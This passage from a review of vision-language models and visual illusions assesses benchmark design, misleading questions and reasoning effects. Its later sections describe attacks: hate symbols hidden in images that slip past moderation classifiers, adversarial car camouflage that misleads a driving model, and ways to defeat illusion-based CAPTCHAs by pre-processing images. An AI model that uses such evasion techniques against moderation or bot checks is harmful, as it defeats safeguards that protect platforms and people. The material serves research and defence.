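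The reasoning scores may also overstate how well models understand the pictures. Once a model knows that a convertible is painted on a van and that people mistake it for a real one, it may be able to explain the illusion without the photograph. The study reports no blind baseline to test this. An answer with several explanations also counts as correct if at least one matches the reference, so a model can gain by listing many possible causes. Without human scores on the questions, it is unclear how far Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall 61.4% falls short of human performance.

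Zhao and colleagues also asked models to describe the pictures freely. About 30–60% of the replies, depending on the model, favoured neither the illusion nor the truth. Most of these ignored the misleading part and described something less important. The researchers suggest this may reflect training that rewards models for avoiding mistakes. However, a model asked only for a general description has no indication that the misleading part matters, so leaving it out isn't necessarily evasive.

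### Do ordinary vision benchmarks test vision?

Questions that a model can answer from the text alone are common outside illusion research too. In *MMGist* (2026), five models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, without seeing the diagrams. The share varies by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the gain in accuracy from adding images ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

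However, a low blind score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark tests close observation. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. Without images, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, about the level of guessing, so the models did use the pictures. But with 75% of the picture blacked out, they still scored 76–81%. Seeing part of a baseball field, for example, may be enough for a model to answer that there is a glove.

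Lan and colleagues then used an image generator to replace the object each question was about with an unrelated one. The correct answer was now "no", but six models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. This is stronger evidence than their tests with blacked-out objects, because a black shape can still reveal an object's outline. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 90% of the questions about blacked-out objects and 35% of those about replaced ones.

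The models' internal probabilities revealed changes that accuracy missed. Lan and colleagues measured

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p is the probability that the model gives each answer. A positive value means that it favours "yes". When the object disappeared, Δ usually fell but often stayed above zero. The model had become less certain, yet its answer, and therefore the accuracy score, didn't change.

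Adding an "unknown" option didn't solve the problem, because six of the seven models never chose it when given no image. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when noise covered most of the image, but never when the image was missing. How often a model chooses "unknown" may therefore reflect its reaction to a strange-looking image rather than its ability to detect missing evidence.

### What a sound illusion benchmark needs

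Researchers can create a matched control for a photograph if they plan for one. They could photograph the man with an ordinary beer can close to the camera, then with a giant model of a can as far away as he is. The two pictures would look similar, but the correct answer to "Is the can larger than the man's head?" would differ. The DataCV Workshop, whose organisers include two of VIA-Bench's creators, also calls for matched controls.

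The wording of a question has to make clear whether it is about fact or appearance. For motion, a tester could ask, "Do most people see this pattern move?" and show both the rotating snakes and the version with a colour order that people don't see as moving. A model that gave the same answer every time would be right about only half of the pictures. The correct answers would have to come from human viewers, because they can't be measured from the image file.

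Wang and Wang found that JPEG compression can give different colour values to two areas that originally had the same colour. A model that measured the areas exactly could then be marked wrong for saying that their colours differ. Researchers should therefore check the colours in the final file and decide how large a difference counts.

Blind tests, in which a model answers without seeing the images, need repetition because a model sometimes guesses correctly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, a model tested this way solved 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four in all three. Most of the 67 successes probably came from lucky guesses rather than faulty questions. A question's wording can still reveal the answer, as when one described rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and the model correctly inferred a recent flood.

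A standard blind test, which withholds the images, can miss patterns that a model would learn through training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a text-only model on some of the questions and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, this raised the model's blind score by 17.9 percentage points, so the wording contained patterns that it could exploit. On MMMU, training added little, but GPT-4o already answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images by using general knowledge. Designers therefore need blind tests both with and without training.

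But removing every question that models can answer without the image can create a new shortcut. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images and filtered out the questions they could solve, with a stricter standard for formats that make guessing easy. If the questions asked for the number of fingers on normal and altered hands, this filter would remove many of the normal hands, because "five" is the obvious guess. A model could then do well by never answering "five". A better set would keep equal numbers of both, with a separate score for each.

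The blind baseline should also come from the same model as the score with images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports the visual gain only for open models, partly because of the cost of testing commercial ones. VIA-Bench's blind score comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which Hou and colleagues didn't test with images, so it doesn't show how much Gemini 3 Pro or o3 gained from the images.

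Finally, some of the test pictures and questions should stay private. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt made models more accurate when they were given no images, which suggests that the models had learned patterns from its published questions.

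## Misleading questions and longer reasoning

The wording of a question can lead a model to a wrong answer about a picture it would otherwise read correctly. TruthfulVQA tests this with three multiple-choice questions about every picture. The first is about something plainly visible. The second contains a misleading hint, and the third comes after a few statements that build up a false premise.

One picture in the dataset shows a man at a door and a wall painting of monsters from the film *Monsters, Inc.*, which seem to be entering through the door. The table shows how the three levels could apply to this picture, along with the average accuracy of more than 50 models on the whole dataset. The first two questions are invented, and the third is a shortened version of the real one.

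| Level | Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain perception | How many people are in the picture? | 81.85% |
| Misleading hint | Which monster will step into the room first? | 55.37% |
| False premise | Hosts usually prepare for guests, and the man may have met the monsters before. Did he invite them? | 44.96% |

The picture stays the same, so the fall of almost 37 percentage points comes from the questions, but these differ in subject as well as wording. A model can count the people without noticing that the monsters are painted, but it needs to notice this to reject the idea of an invitation. A cleaner test would ask about the invitation with and without the preceding statements.

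These scores don't isolate the effect of the picture either. That would require a matched ordinary image, such as the same man greeting actors in monster costumes. A model may also be able to answer some questions without the picture. For example, one question is whether modern horses, said to be as intelligent as five-year-old children, can now play the accordion while sitting. Fang and colleagues report no baseline without images, which would show how common such questions are.

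They also report that most models average between 68% and 79% accuracy over the three levels. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average is 60.7%. If three quarters of the models averaged 73%, the rest would have to average about 24%, slightly below random guessing.

### Logit advantage loss

Accuracy doesn't show how close a model came to changing its answer. Fang and colleagues therefore also use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to the options before it converts them into probabilities. The logit advantage at level i is

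A(i) = logit of the correct option − highest logit among the wrong options.

It is positive when the model favours the correct answer. The logit advantage loss between two levels is A(i) − A(j).

Suppose the correct option has a logit of 5 on the plain question and its best rival has 3. With a misleading hint, the correct option falls to 4 and the best rival rises to 4.5. The correct option's advantage drops by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, with 1 coming from its own lower logit and 1.5 from the rival's higher one. The correct option was about 7.4 times as likely as its rival before the hint and about 0.6 times as likely after it.

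Models use different scales for their logits, so Fang and colleagues divide each advantage by the gap between the highest and lowest logits at that level. If the lowest logit in the example is 1 at both levels, the advantages become 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 and −0.5 ÷ 3.5 = −0.14, and the normalised loss is 0.64.

Fang and colleagues used this measure to compare three reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with chat versions that usually answer more directly. With the misleading hints, QVQ-72B lost 0.89, Mulberry-Qwen2-VL-7B lost 0.71 and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 0.53. The chat versions generally lost less.

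A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives more wrong answers, because the measure also depends on how decisive the model is. Suppose two models' accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. If one model's normalised advantage is always 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, its average falls from 0.6 to 0. If the other's is always 0.5 when it is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, its average falls from 0.3 to 0. The first loss is twice as large, although both models make the same number of errors. Reasoning could make a model more decisive, since the model has often reached an answer in its chain of thought before it chooses an option.

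### Are reasoning models less truthful?

Fang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truthful than chat models when pictures and questions are misleading, and call this an inverse scaling law. They propose that reasoning models commit to one interpretation early and elaborate on it ("depth-first" search), while chat models consider several before answering (a more "breadth-first" search).

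They illustrate this with the man at the door. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a chat model, answered that the monsters were painted on the wall and that nobody had literally invited them. QVQ-72B, a reasoning model, described the monsters as looking like cartoon characters from the film, but its response never mentioned that they might be a painting. It described the man as welcoming them and concluded that he appeared to have invited them. This fits the depth-first account, but it is a single case that the researchers selected.

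In the wider comparison, Fang and colleagues base the inverse scaling law on a figure that ranks models by an unusual measure, the inverse variance of their accuracy across the three levels. Models with steadier accuracy rank higher, so a model that scored 40% at every level would rank above one that scored 95%, 80% and 70%. The ranking therefore can't establish by itself that reasoning models give fewer correct answers.

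Fang and colleagues also tested two predictions of the depth-first account. The first is that reasoning models should be overconfident, because each step reinforces the initial interpretation. They asked nine models to state their confidence and calculated the calibration error. The chat models had errors between 0.16 and 0.25, and the reasoning models had higher errors. For example, the error was 0.188 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.325 for the reasoning model QVQ-72B.

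QVQ-72B can't be a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, though Fang and colleagues treat the two as a matched pair. By their own list, QVQ-72B came out in December 2024, a month before Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The older Qwen2-VL-72B, which they also tested, would probably be a fairer comparison.

A higher calibration error also doesn't show that confidence grew during the reasoning, because the whole difference could come from accuracy. If both models stated 90% confidence on every question, for example, errors of 0.188 and 0.325 would mean accuracies of about 71% and 58%. The researchers could test the prediction directly by asking a model for its confidence after each reasoning step.

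The second test is stronger because it keeps the model the same. When Fang and colleagues told five chat models to reason step by step, accuracy fell by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points in all five. This is good evidence that the instruction lowered accuracy on these questions. But the standard prompt asked for the answer "at the end of your response", so the models could already reason a little without being told to.

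The losses don't show why longer reasoning did harm. Fang and colleagues themselves mention that models tend to attend less to the image as their responses get longer, which would lower accuracy however many interpretations they considered. A model may also repeat the false premise in its own words and then treat it as fact. Testing the depth-first account would require varying the number of interpretations while keeping the reasoning about the same length, for example by asking for two interpretations of the image before an answer.

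The reasoning that Hou and colleagues examined on VIA-Bench only partly supports the account. Models that misperceived a picture then justified the mistake. But some that perceived it correctly went back and forth, using words such as "wait" and "but", before choosing the usual answer, so they had considered an alternative.

### TruthfulJudge

Fang and colleagues also asked models open-ended versions of the multiple-choice questions. Open-ended answers need a judge, so the team trained TruthfulJudge, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 7,100 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. Given a question, a reference answer and two responses, TruthfulJudge writes a critique and then picks the better response.

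On 812 other pairs, TruthfulJudge agreed with the human choice 88.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 57.0% for GPT-4o. Writing a critique seems to matter, because a version trained to pick a winner without writing one agreed only 57.5% of the time.

The 88.4% may be too high. Four models answered each question, so one question could produce six pairs. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all pairs from one question together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the pairs at random, the judge had already trained on many of the test questions.

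Human preference also depends on qualities other than truthfulness. In one training example, both answers correctly count two people in a picture. The critique ranks the bare "2" above an answer that also explains why one person looks small, because the explanation is unnecessary. A judge trained on such examples may learn to favour short answers.

That could affect the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with a rating of 1618.5, while QVQ-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the lowest group, with ratings between 1368.8 and 1440.7. LLaVA-Mistral-7B, a small model from January 2024, was well above both at 1512.1, but it is unlikely to have been better at interpreting the pictures. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes models less truthful.

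### Reasoning on other misleading images

TruthfulVQA tested only models from April 2025 or earlier. The table shows how reasoning affected results in other tests, several of which used newer models.

| Test | Model | Type of reasoning | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step prompt | −0.2 |
| VIA-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Step-by-step prompt | +1.0 |
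| VIA-Bench | InternVL3.5-8B | Thinking mode | +0.1 |
| IlluChar, realistic scenes | Qwen3-VL-8B | Step-by-step prompt | +0.1 |
| IlluChar, realistic scenes | GLM-4.5V | Step-by-step prompt | −0.2 |
| CounterCount, altered pictures | Average of four open models | Thinking mode | +3.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, undamaged pictures | Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate thinking version | +14.8 |
| MissingBench-Verified, edited pictures | GPT-5.2 | Highest effort instead of none | −7.7 |

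Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.01% on VIA-Bench with the normal prompt, 54.86% when told to think step by step, and 54.32% with a longer prompt that included guidance on how to reason. The step-by-step prompt is a weak test of whether reasoning helps, because the model already reasons before it answers.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's small gain depends on motion illusions, where its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 93.7%. Hou and colleagues attribute this rise to the assumption that pictures don't move. Without the motion category, the model's average accuracy would have fallen from 41.8% to 40.0%. Its accuracy on Gestalt illusions fell from 34.4% to 27.8%.

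For InternVL3.5-8B, the effect of thinking depends on the scoring method. Thinking raised the average by 2.5 points when the program that searches for an option letter scored the answers, but lowered it by 2.3 points when a language model judged them. With thinking off, the two methods agreed exactly, so the longer responses were probably harder to score.

Step-by-step reasoning also failed to reveal hidden characters. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's score went from 3.8% to 3.9% in realistic scenes, and GLM-4.5V's went from 4.9% to 4.7%. As described earlier, blurring and shrinking the picture helped far more.

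Reasoning helped a little when a model had to count altered parts. Alzahrani and colleagues switched on thinking for two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points with multiple-choice questions and by 4.6 points when the models wrote the number themselves. The share of answers that gave the usual number fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points respectively, so thinking weakened the influence of the prior. This is evidence that reasoning does not always reinforce a model's first impression.

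The gain is uncertain, though, because the models sampled their answers at random with thinking on but always chose the most likely words with it off, and each thinking result comes from a single run. The gain is also no larger than the average of 4.3 points that 16 models gained from a short warning that some pictures were altered.

### Reasoning on damaged images

In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues compared direct answers, answers to a step-by-step prompt, and answers from separate "Thinking" versions of the models. The table shows percent accuracy on clean pictures and on damaged ones, averaged over all 133 kinds and levels of damage. The averages for damaged pictures were calculated from the published drops and, for direct answers, from the relative corruption errors.

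| Model and method | MMBench: clean / damaged | MMMU-Pro: clean / damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 88.4 / 86.5 | 31.5 / 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 86.9 / 84.4 | 32.1 / 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Thinking | 89.3 / 87.5 | 43.5 / 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 90.2 / 87.7 | 35.2 / 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 89.6 / 86.4 | 42.0 / 38.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 91.1 / 88.1 | 50.0 / 46.2 |

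The Thinking versions had the highest accuracy on both clean and damaged pictures. Their advantage was large on MMMU-Pro, which requires academic knowledge and several steps of reasoning, but about one point or less on MMBench. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy on MMBench for both models. Training a model to reason therefore seems to work better than prompting it to, at least in this model family.

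Score drops alone can make the Thinking versions look more fragile than the direct ones. On MMMU-Pro, the most harmful alteration lowered Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking's score by 23.1 points, to 26.9%, and the direct version's by 9.0 points, to 26.2%. The Thinking version lost most of its advantage but still scored slightly higher.

### More effort on missing parts

Of these studies, only the one by Guo and colleagues varied how long a model reasoned. They asked GPT-5.2, at five levels of reasoning effort, whether a part they had erased from a picture was visible. The table shows its answers in percent.

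| Effort | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 8.5 | 26.3 |
| Low | 66.1 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| Medium | 60.2 | 12.7 | 27.1 |
| High | 57.6 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| Highest | 57.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 |

Accuracy fell from 66.1% at low effort to 57.6% at the highest, a difference of ten pictures out of 118. Guo and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). Their test treated the two sets of answers as independent, although both sets concern the same pictures. Comparing the answers picture by picture could have detected a smaller effect.

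At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 called the missing part "clearly visible" least often and "hard to see" most often. It gave fewer confident wrong answers than it did without reasoning, but also fewer correct ones. Longer reasoning seems to have made the model more hesitant, whereas the depth-first account predicts that it would grow more confident in a mistake.

Guo and colleagues told every model to write out its reasoning before its final answer, even when the built-in reasoning was off. The models therefore did some reasoning even at the lowest setting, so the experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

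### What might explain the different results

Whether longer reasoning helps probably depends mostly on the cause of the error. If the encoder or the language model has not extracted a hidden character, more text adds no information about it. If the model has some evidence but relies on a prior, reasoning may lead it to check the image again, as the gains on CounterCount suggest. It can also lead the model to dismiss the evidence. For example, an aeroplane without engines is so implausible that a model may infer that the engines are in shadow.

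The wording of the question also matters. CounterCount asks neutral questions, while most of TruthfulVQA's are misleading. A model that reasons longer about a question may follow its wording more closely, whether that wording helps or misleads. In Watanabe's test of classical illusions, thinking made a warning about appearances more effective, and it could likewise make a false premise more harmful.

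These studies did not directly test whether misleading wording explains the harm from reasoning. Fang and colleagues report one overall drop in performance for each chat model that reasoned step by step, so it is unclear whether the drops came only from the misleading questions or also from the plain ones. A better experiment would compare a neutral and a misleading question about the same fact in the same picture, each with reasoning on and off. If the wording is responsible, reasoning should lower performance only on the misleading question.

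Training may explain some of the remaining differences. Several of the reasoning models in TruthfulVQA were early attempts to add long reasoning to an existing chat model, and QVQ-72B was a preview. The four models in the CounterCount comparison came out in 2026 with a built-in thinking mode. But the two tests used different pictures and questions, so comparing them can't show whether newer training solved the problem.

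### Reasoning with image tools

Written reasoning doesn't change the picture a model receives. But some reasoning models can also crop, enlarge or edit a picture while they work, which could supply evidence missing from the first view.

Guo and colleagues' tools for cropping pictures and adjusting their contrast raised accuracy on the erased parts by at most about five points. With the tools, Qwen 3.5 Flash made the most serious error, calling the missing part "clearly visible", in 40.7% of the pictures, down from 51.7% without them. Its answers mostly shifted to "hard to see" rather than "not visible". On the unedited pictures, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.2%, while that of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus rose by about two points.

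Hou and colleagues credit OpenAI's o3 with good results on VIA-Bench partly because of its ability to "think with images", but they did not compare o3 with and without that ability. o3 also scored below random choice on anomalies, even though a close-up should help with tasks such as counting fingers.

Close-ups have helped more when the problem was lost detail, as in Vohra and Xu's tests with small objects. When an engine has been erased, the first view may already show clearly that it is missing. A closer view then adds little evidence, and the model can still explain away the absence.

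The model also has to choose the right edit. A hidden-pattern image, for example, needs blurring or shrinking rather than a close-up, but the tools in Guo and colleagues' test could not blur or shrink images. A useful test of current models would let them crop, blur or shrink several kinds of misleading image, and would record which tool a model chose and whether it changed its answer after seeing the result.

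## Misleading images used as attacks

A model's mistake about a picture becomes a security problem when the person who controls the picture gains from the mistake and a system acts on the model's answer. This can happen when someone hides a hate symbol in a picture of a winter cabin and uploads it to spread the symbol, and a moderation model decides whether the picture stays online. A spoon that looks bent in water meets none of these conditions.

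### Hidden hate in real use

Extremists have used hidden-pattern images since at least 2023. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) describes how users of the message board 4chan hid antisemitic caricatures, Nazi symbols and slogans in AI-generated scenes and urged others to do the same. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, adds examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok.

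At least one such image also appeared offline. In April 2024, a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range with an image of Hitler hidden in it. According to ADL, the billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". It is unclear whether those filters were software or people.

These cases show that people make and share such images, but they are weaker evidence that the images fool automated moderation, because neither source measured how many a platform's software caught. An image can also stay online for reasons other than fooling the software. For example, ADL suggests that platforms may have no explicit rule against hateful AI-generated content.

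### What moderation models miss

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured detection directly in *Hate in Plain Sight*. They generated 1,860 pictures, each combining an ordinary scene with one of 62 slurs or hate symbols. Three members of the team found a complete, recognisable message in 1,571 of them, which became the HatefulIllusion dataset. The message was obvious at once in 1,031 pictures. In the other 540, the three found it only after the picture was blurred or shrunk. They knew which messages to look for, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer.

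The researchers tested six moderation classifiers, which label a picture as safe or unsafe, and nine vision-language models, which they asked whether the picture contained hateful content. For a selection of these systems, the table shows the percentage of pictures each one flagged when the message was in plain view and when it was hidden.

| Model | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
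|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open classifier) | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft's multimodal classifier | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Q16 was the best classifier on hidden messages. Among vision-language models, the open model LLaVA-NeXT did best, scoring 10.2% on slurs and 9.0% on symbols with a step-by-step prompt.

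The commercial classifiers missed most of the messages even in plain view, so their low scores on hidden ones are weak evidence that the illusions fooled them. GPT-4o's perfect scores on plain messages are also uninformative, because Qu and colleagues kept only messages that GPT-4o considered hateful. Gemini 2, which gives a fairer comparison, flagged nearly 90% of the plain messages but only 7.2% of the hidden slurs and 5.4% of the hidden symbols that the annotators had spotted at once. It flagged none of the fainter hidden messages.

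LLaVA-NeXT's 10.2% probably doesn't mean that it could read the slurs. When asked to name the hidden message, it was right for 1.5% of the slurs and 0.2% of the symbols, so its "yes" answers may have been mostly guesses.

In 260 similar pictures that hid a single digit, the best model named the digit only 9.5% of the time, so the models' main problem was not a lack of knowledge about hate symbols. As in the tests of hidden characters described earlier, the models seem to pick up the fine detail of the scene and miss the coarse pattern.

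All these scores are the share of hateful pictures that a model flagged. A model that flagged everything would score 100%, and the researchers did not report how often the models flagged harmless pictures. Their simplest remedy, blurring the picture and then strengthening its contrast, raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Some of that gain could come from the models being more likely to flag any processed picture, hateful or not.

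Qu and colleagues also trained a classifier on equal numbers of hateful and harmless hidden-pattern images. It classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, a figure that counts false alarms as errors. But they don't report whether the training and test images hid different messages. If the messages were the same, the classifier only had to recognise familiar symbols in new scenes.

The models in this study date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers reported the weaknesses to the platforms, so current services may do better.

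### Adaptive View Retrieval

Chen and Soydaner developed a detector that uses several processed versions of a picture, because no single filter reveals every message. They call it Adaptive View Retrieval. It works as follows:

1. A program makes seven views of the picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, one that traces and joins edges, three that separate a figure from its background, and one with heavy blur.
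2. The program makes the same seven views of every template in a library of known slurs and symbols.
3. The image encoder CLIP converts each view into an embedding. Small trained networks then adjust the embeddings so that a picture and its matching template end up close together.
4. Another small network, called the gate, assigns a weight to each view of the picture. The system compares the picture with each template, view by view, and picks the template with the highest weighted similarity.
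5. A final network combines the embeddings of the picture's seven views, using the same weights, and decides whether the picture is harmful.

The score of a template in step 4 is

score = τ × Σ (weight of view k × similarity between view k of the picture and view k of the template),

where the sum covers the seven views and τ is a scaling factor that is the same for every template. Suppose the gate gives the blurred view a weight of 0.8, the original 0.2 and the others zero. A template with a similarity of 0.9 in the blurred view and 0.1 in the original scores 0.74τ. Another with similarities of 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.38τ. The first template wins even though the unprocessed picture looks more like the second.

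The gate relied mainly on the blurred view for slurs. For clearly visible symbols, it mixed the blurred and figure-ground views, and it shifted towards the blurred view as the symbols became fainter.

The system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on HatefulIllusion pictures whose messages had not appeared in training. A version trained only on the original view reached 79.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful pictures that the system flags (95.9%) and the share of harmless ones that it lets through (90.6%). Flagging every picture would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

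The 93.2% therefore can't be compared with the 24.5% of hidden symbols that Q16 flagged. Even with no false alarms, Q16's balanced accuracy would be only about 62%. A closer comparison is with Chen and Soydaner's detection rates on hateful pictures alone, which were 99.4% for slurs and 96.4% for symbols. Both are higher than the overall rate of 95.9%, so they must come from a somewhat different set of pictures. Their system also had the advantage of training on pictures from the same dataset, while Q16 was an existing classifier not adapted to illusions.

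Most of the improvement over the original view comes from using several views. When the researchers weighted all seven views equally, balanced accuracy was 89.1%. Learned weights added about four points, but the full system's results varied by about three points between training runs, so the benefit of learning the weights is less certain. Single filters without training reached at most about 60%, which suggests that a simple blur reveals hidden hate but also causes many false alarms.

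The system made 58 errors on 1,170 test pictures, missing 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagging 17 harmless ones. In one miss, it matched a faint symbol in a natural-looking scene to the template of a digit and judged the picture harmless.

The system wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless test pictures. All of these pictures contained hidden digits, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would flag ordinary photographs, which make up most of what people upload. Cauberghs points to the related difficulty of telling a deliberately hidden message from a chance resemblance, like a face in the clouds.

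The matching step can only identify messages already in the library. Chen and Soydaner note that a platform could add new templates without retraining the system. That might let the system name a new symbol, but it would not change the decision about harm, because the final network never receives the matched template. The researchers also found that performance dropped on families of symbols absent from training. The method is therefore better suited to finding known symbols than to discovering new ones. The researchers recommend keeping people involved in the decisions.

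### Camouflage against driving models

Painted patterns on cars are a boundary case. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered a simulated car with a pattern that misled Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. The pattern is plainly visible, and someone could in principle put it on a real car. But an algorithm tuned it to push the model's internal features as far as possible from those for an unpainted car, so its origin is closer to that of computed noise than to that of the staged images in the rest of this reference.

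A control supports this distinction. The researchers also covered the car with a random pattern, which changed the wording of the model's answers but had a success rate of zero on the three driving tasks, so strange paint alone was not enough to cause the errors they counted.

The tuned pattern succeeded 78% of the time when the camera was 5 metres from the car and 56% of the time at 10 metres, where less of the pattern's detail is visible. It succeeded 78% of the time on planning, 56% on prediction and 28% on perception, an average of 54%. The paper doesn't specify which task the distance results cover. They can't be averages over all three tasks, because both are higher than the overall average of 54%.

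All the tests used images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the attack worked mainly when the attacker had access to the model's internals. The results are also hard to apply to traffic because of the camera angles. The camera was pitched at 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, which probably means it looked down on the car, while a camera behind a windscreen looks almost straight ahead. The attack was weaker at smaller angles. The study measured errors in the model's written answers, not whether a vehicle would have crashed, so it provides no evidence of a successful attack on a real road.

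### Illusions as tests for bots

Website owners can also defend their sites with images that mislead models. A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from bots, so the website controls the picture and benefits when a model misreads it. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version based on hidden-pattern images. The user chooses the correct description of a picture from four options. One names the hidden content, and the others describe the surrounding scene, some at length.

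GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on all 30 pictures, with and without step-by-step prompts. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time, so the answer options must have drawn the models towards wrong answers. Ding and colleagues designed the options to do this, and observed that the models often chose the longest description.

Of 23 people, 20 passed the illusion test on their first attempt. Those who failed mostly recognised the hidden figure as a television character but didn't know its name. In the same researchers' study of existing CAPTCHAs, only 30% of people passed an image test on their first attempt, and 22% passed a reasoning test.

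There appears to be no published test of IllusionCAPTCHA on newer models. GPT-5.2 could read very few of the characters hidden in IlluChar's realistic scenes, so some newer models would probably still struggle with IllusionCAPTCHA's unprocessed pictures. But an attacker could process the pictures first, which Ding and colleagues did not test.

Results on HC-Bench, a similar set of pictures, suggest that processing the images would greatly weaken the defence. Chen and Soydaner gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small open model, the processed views from their detector. The model identified the hidden content in at least one view for 98.2% of the pictures, compared with 17.0% for the originals. That is higher than an attacker could expect, because they wouldn't know which view had produced the right answer. With a multiple-choice CAPTCHA, though, they could check which answer matched one of the options.

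PetaPixel's *This AI-Generated Optical Illusion Test Could Replace CAPTCHAs* (2025) reports that one of IllusionCAPTCHA's creators also expects AI to improve at such tests. He predicts that websites may eventually have to look for tasks that AI can do and people can't.

Ordinary CAPTCHAs already offer limited protection. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten common CAPTCHA types, none of which used illusions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. The models did worse on cluttered web pages and when the test also checked whether their clicks and drags matched the answer.

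*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes IllusionCAPTCHA among the tests that a model can solve from a still image, and proposes a test that hides the answer in movement. A short video shows dots moving against a background of other moving dots. A single frame looks like noise, but people can see a word, an object or a human action when the dots move. The user then chooses from six answers.

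People were right 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4, the best of ten models that used a standard browser tool, scored 16.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It scored 20.8% with its own built-in computer controls. Several models scored exactly 13.5% on words, so they may have given the same default answer.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the background dots, GPT-5.4's score rose to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 13.8% to 68.0%. The models could therefore use the website and recognise many of the targets, but couldn't separate them from the moving background. Giving them frames directly, at ten per second, raised the best score on the full test only to 20.9%. The models still struggled to recognise human actions without the background, and the best score on the frames was 33.2%.

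The test covered only models released by early 2026, so it doesn't show whether newer ones still fail. The researchers also assumed an attacker who relies on a model working through the browser. They did not test an attacker who first analyses the motion with separate software, which could expose the hidden shape much as blurring exposes a hidden word in a still picture.
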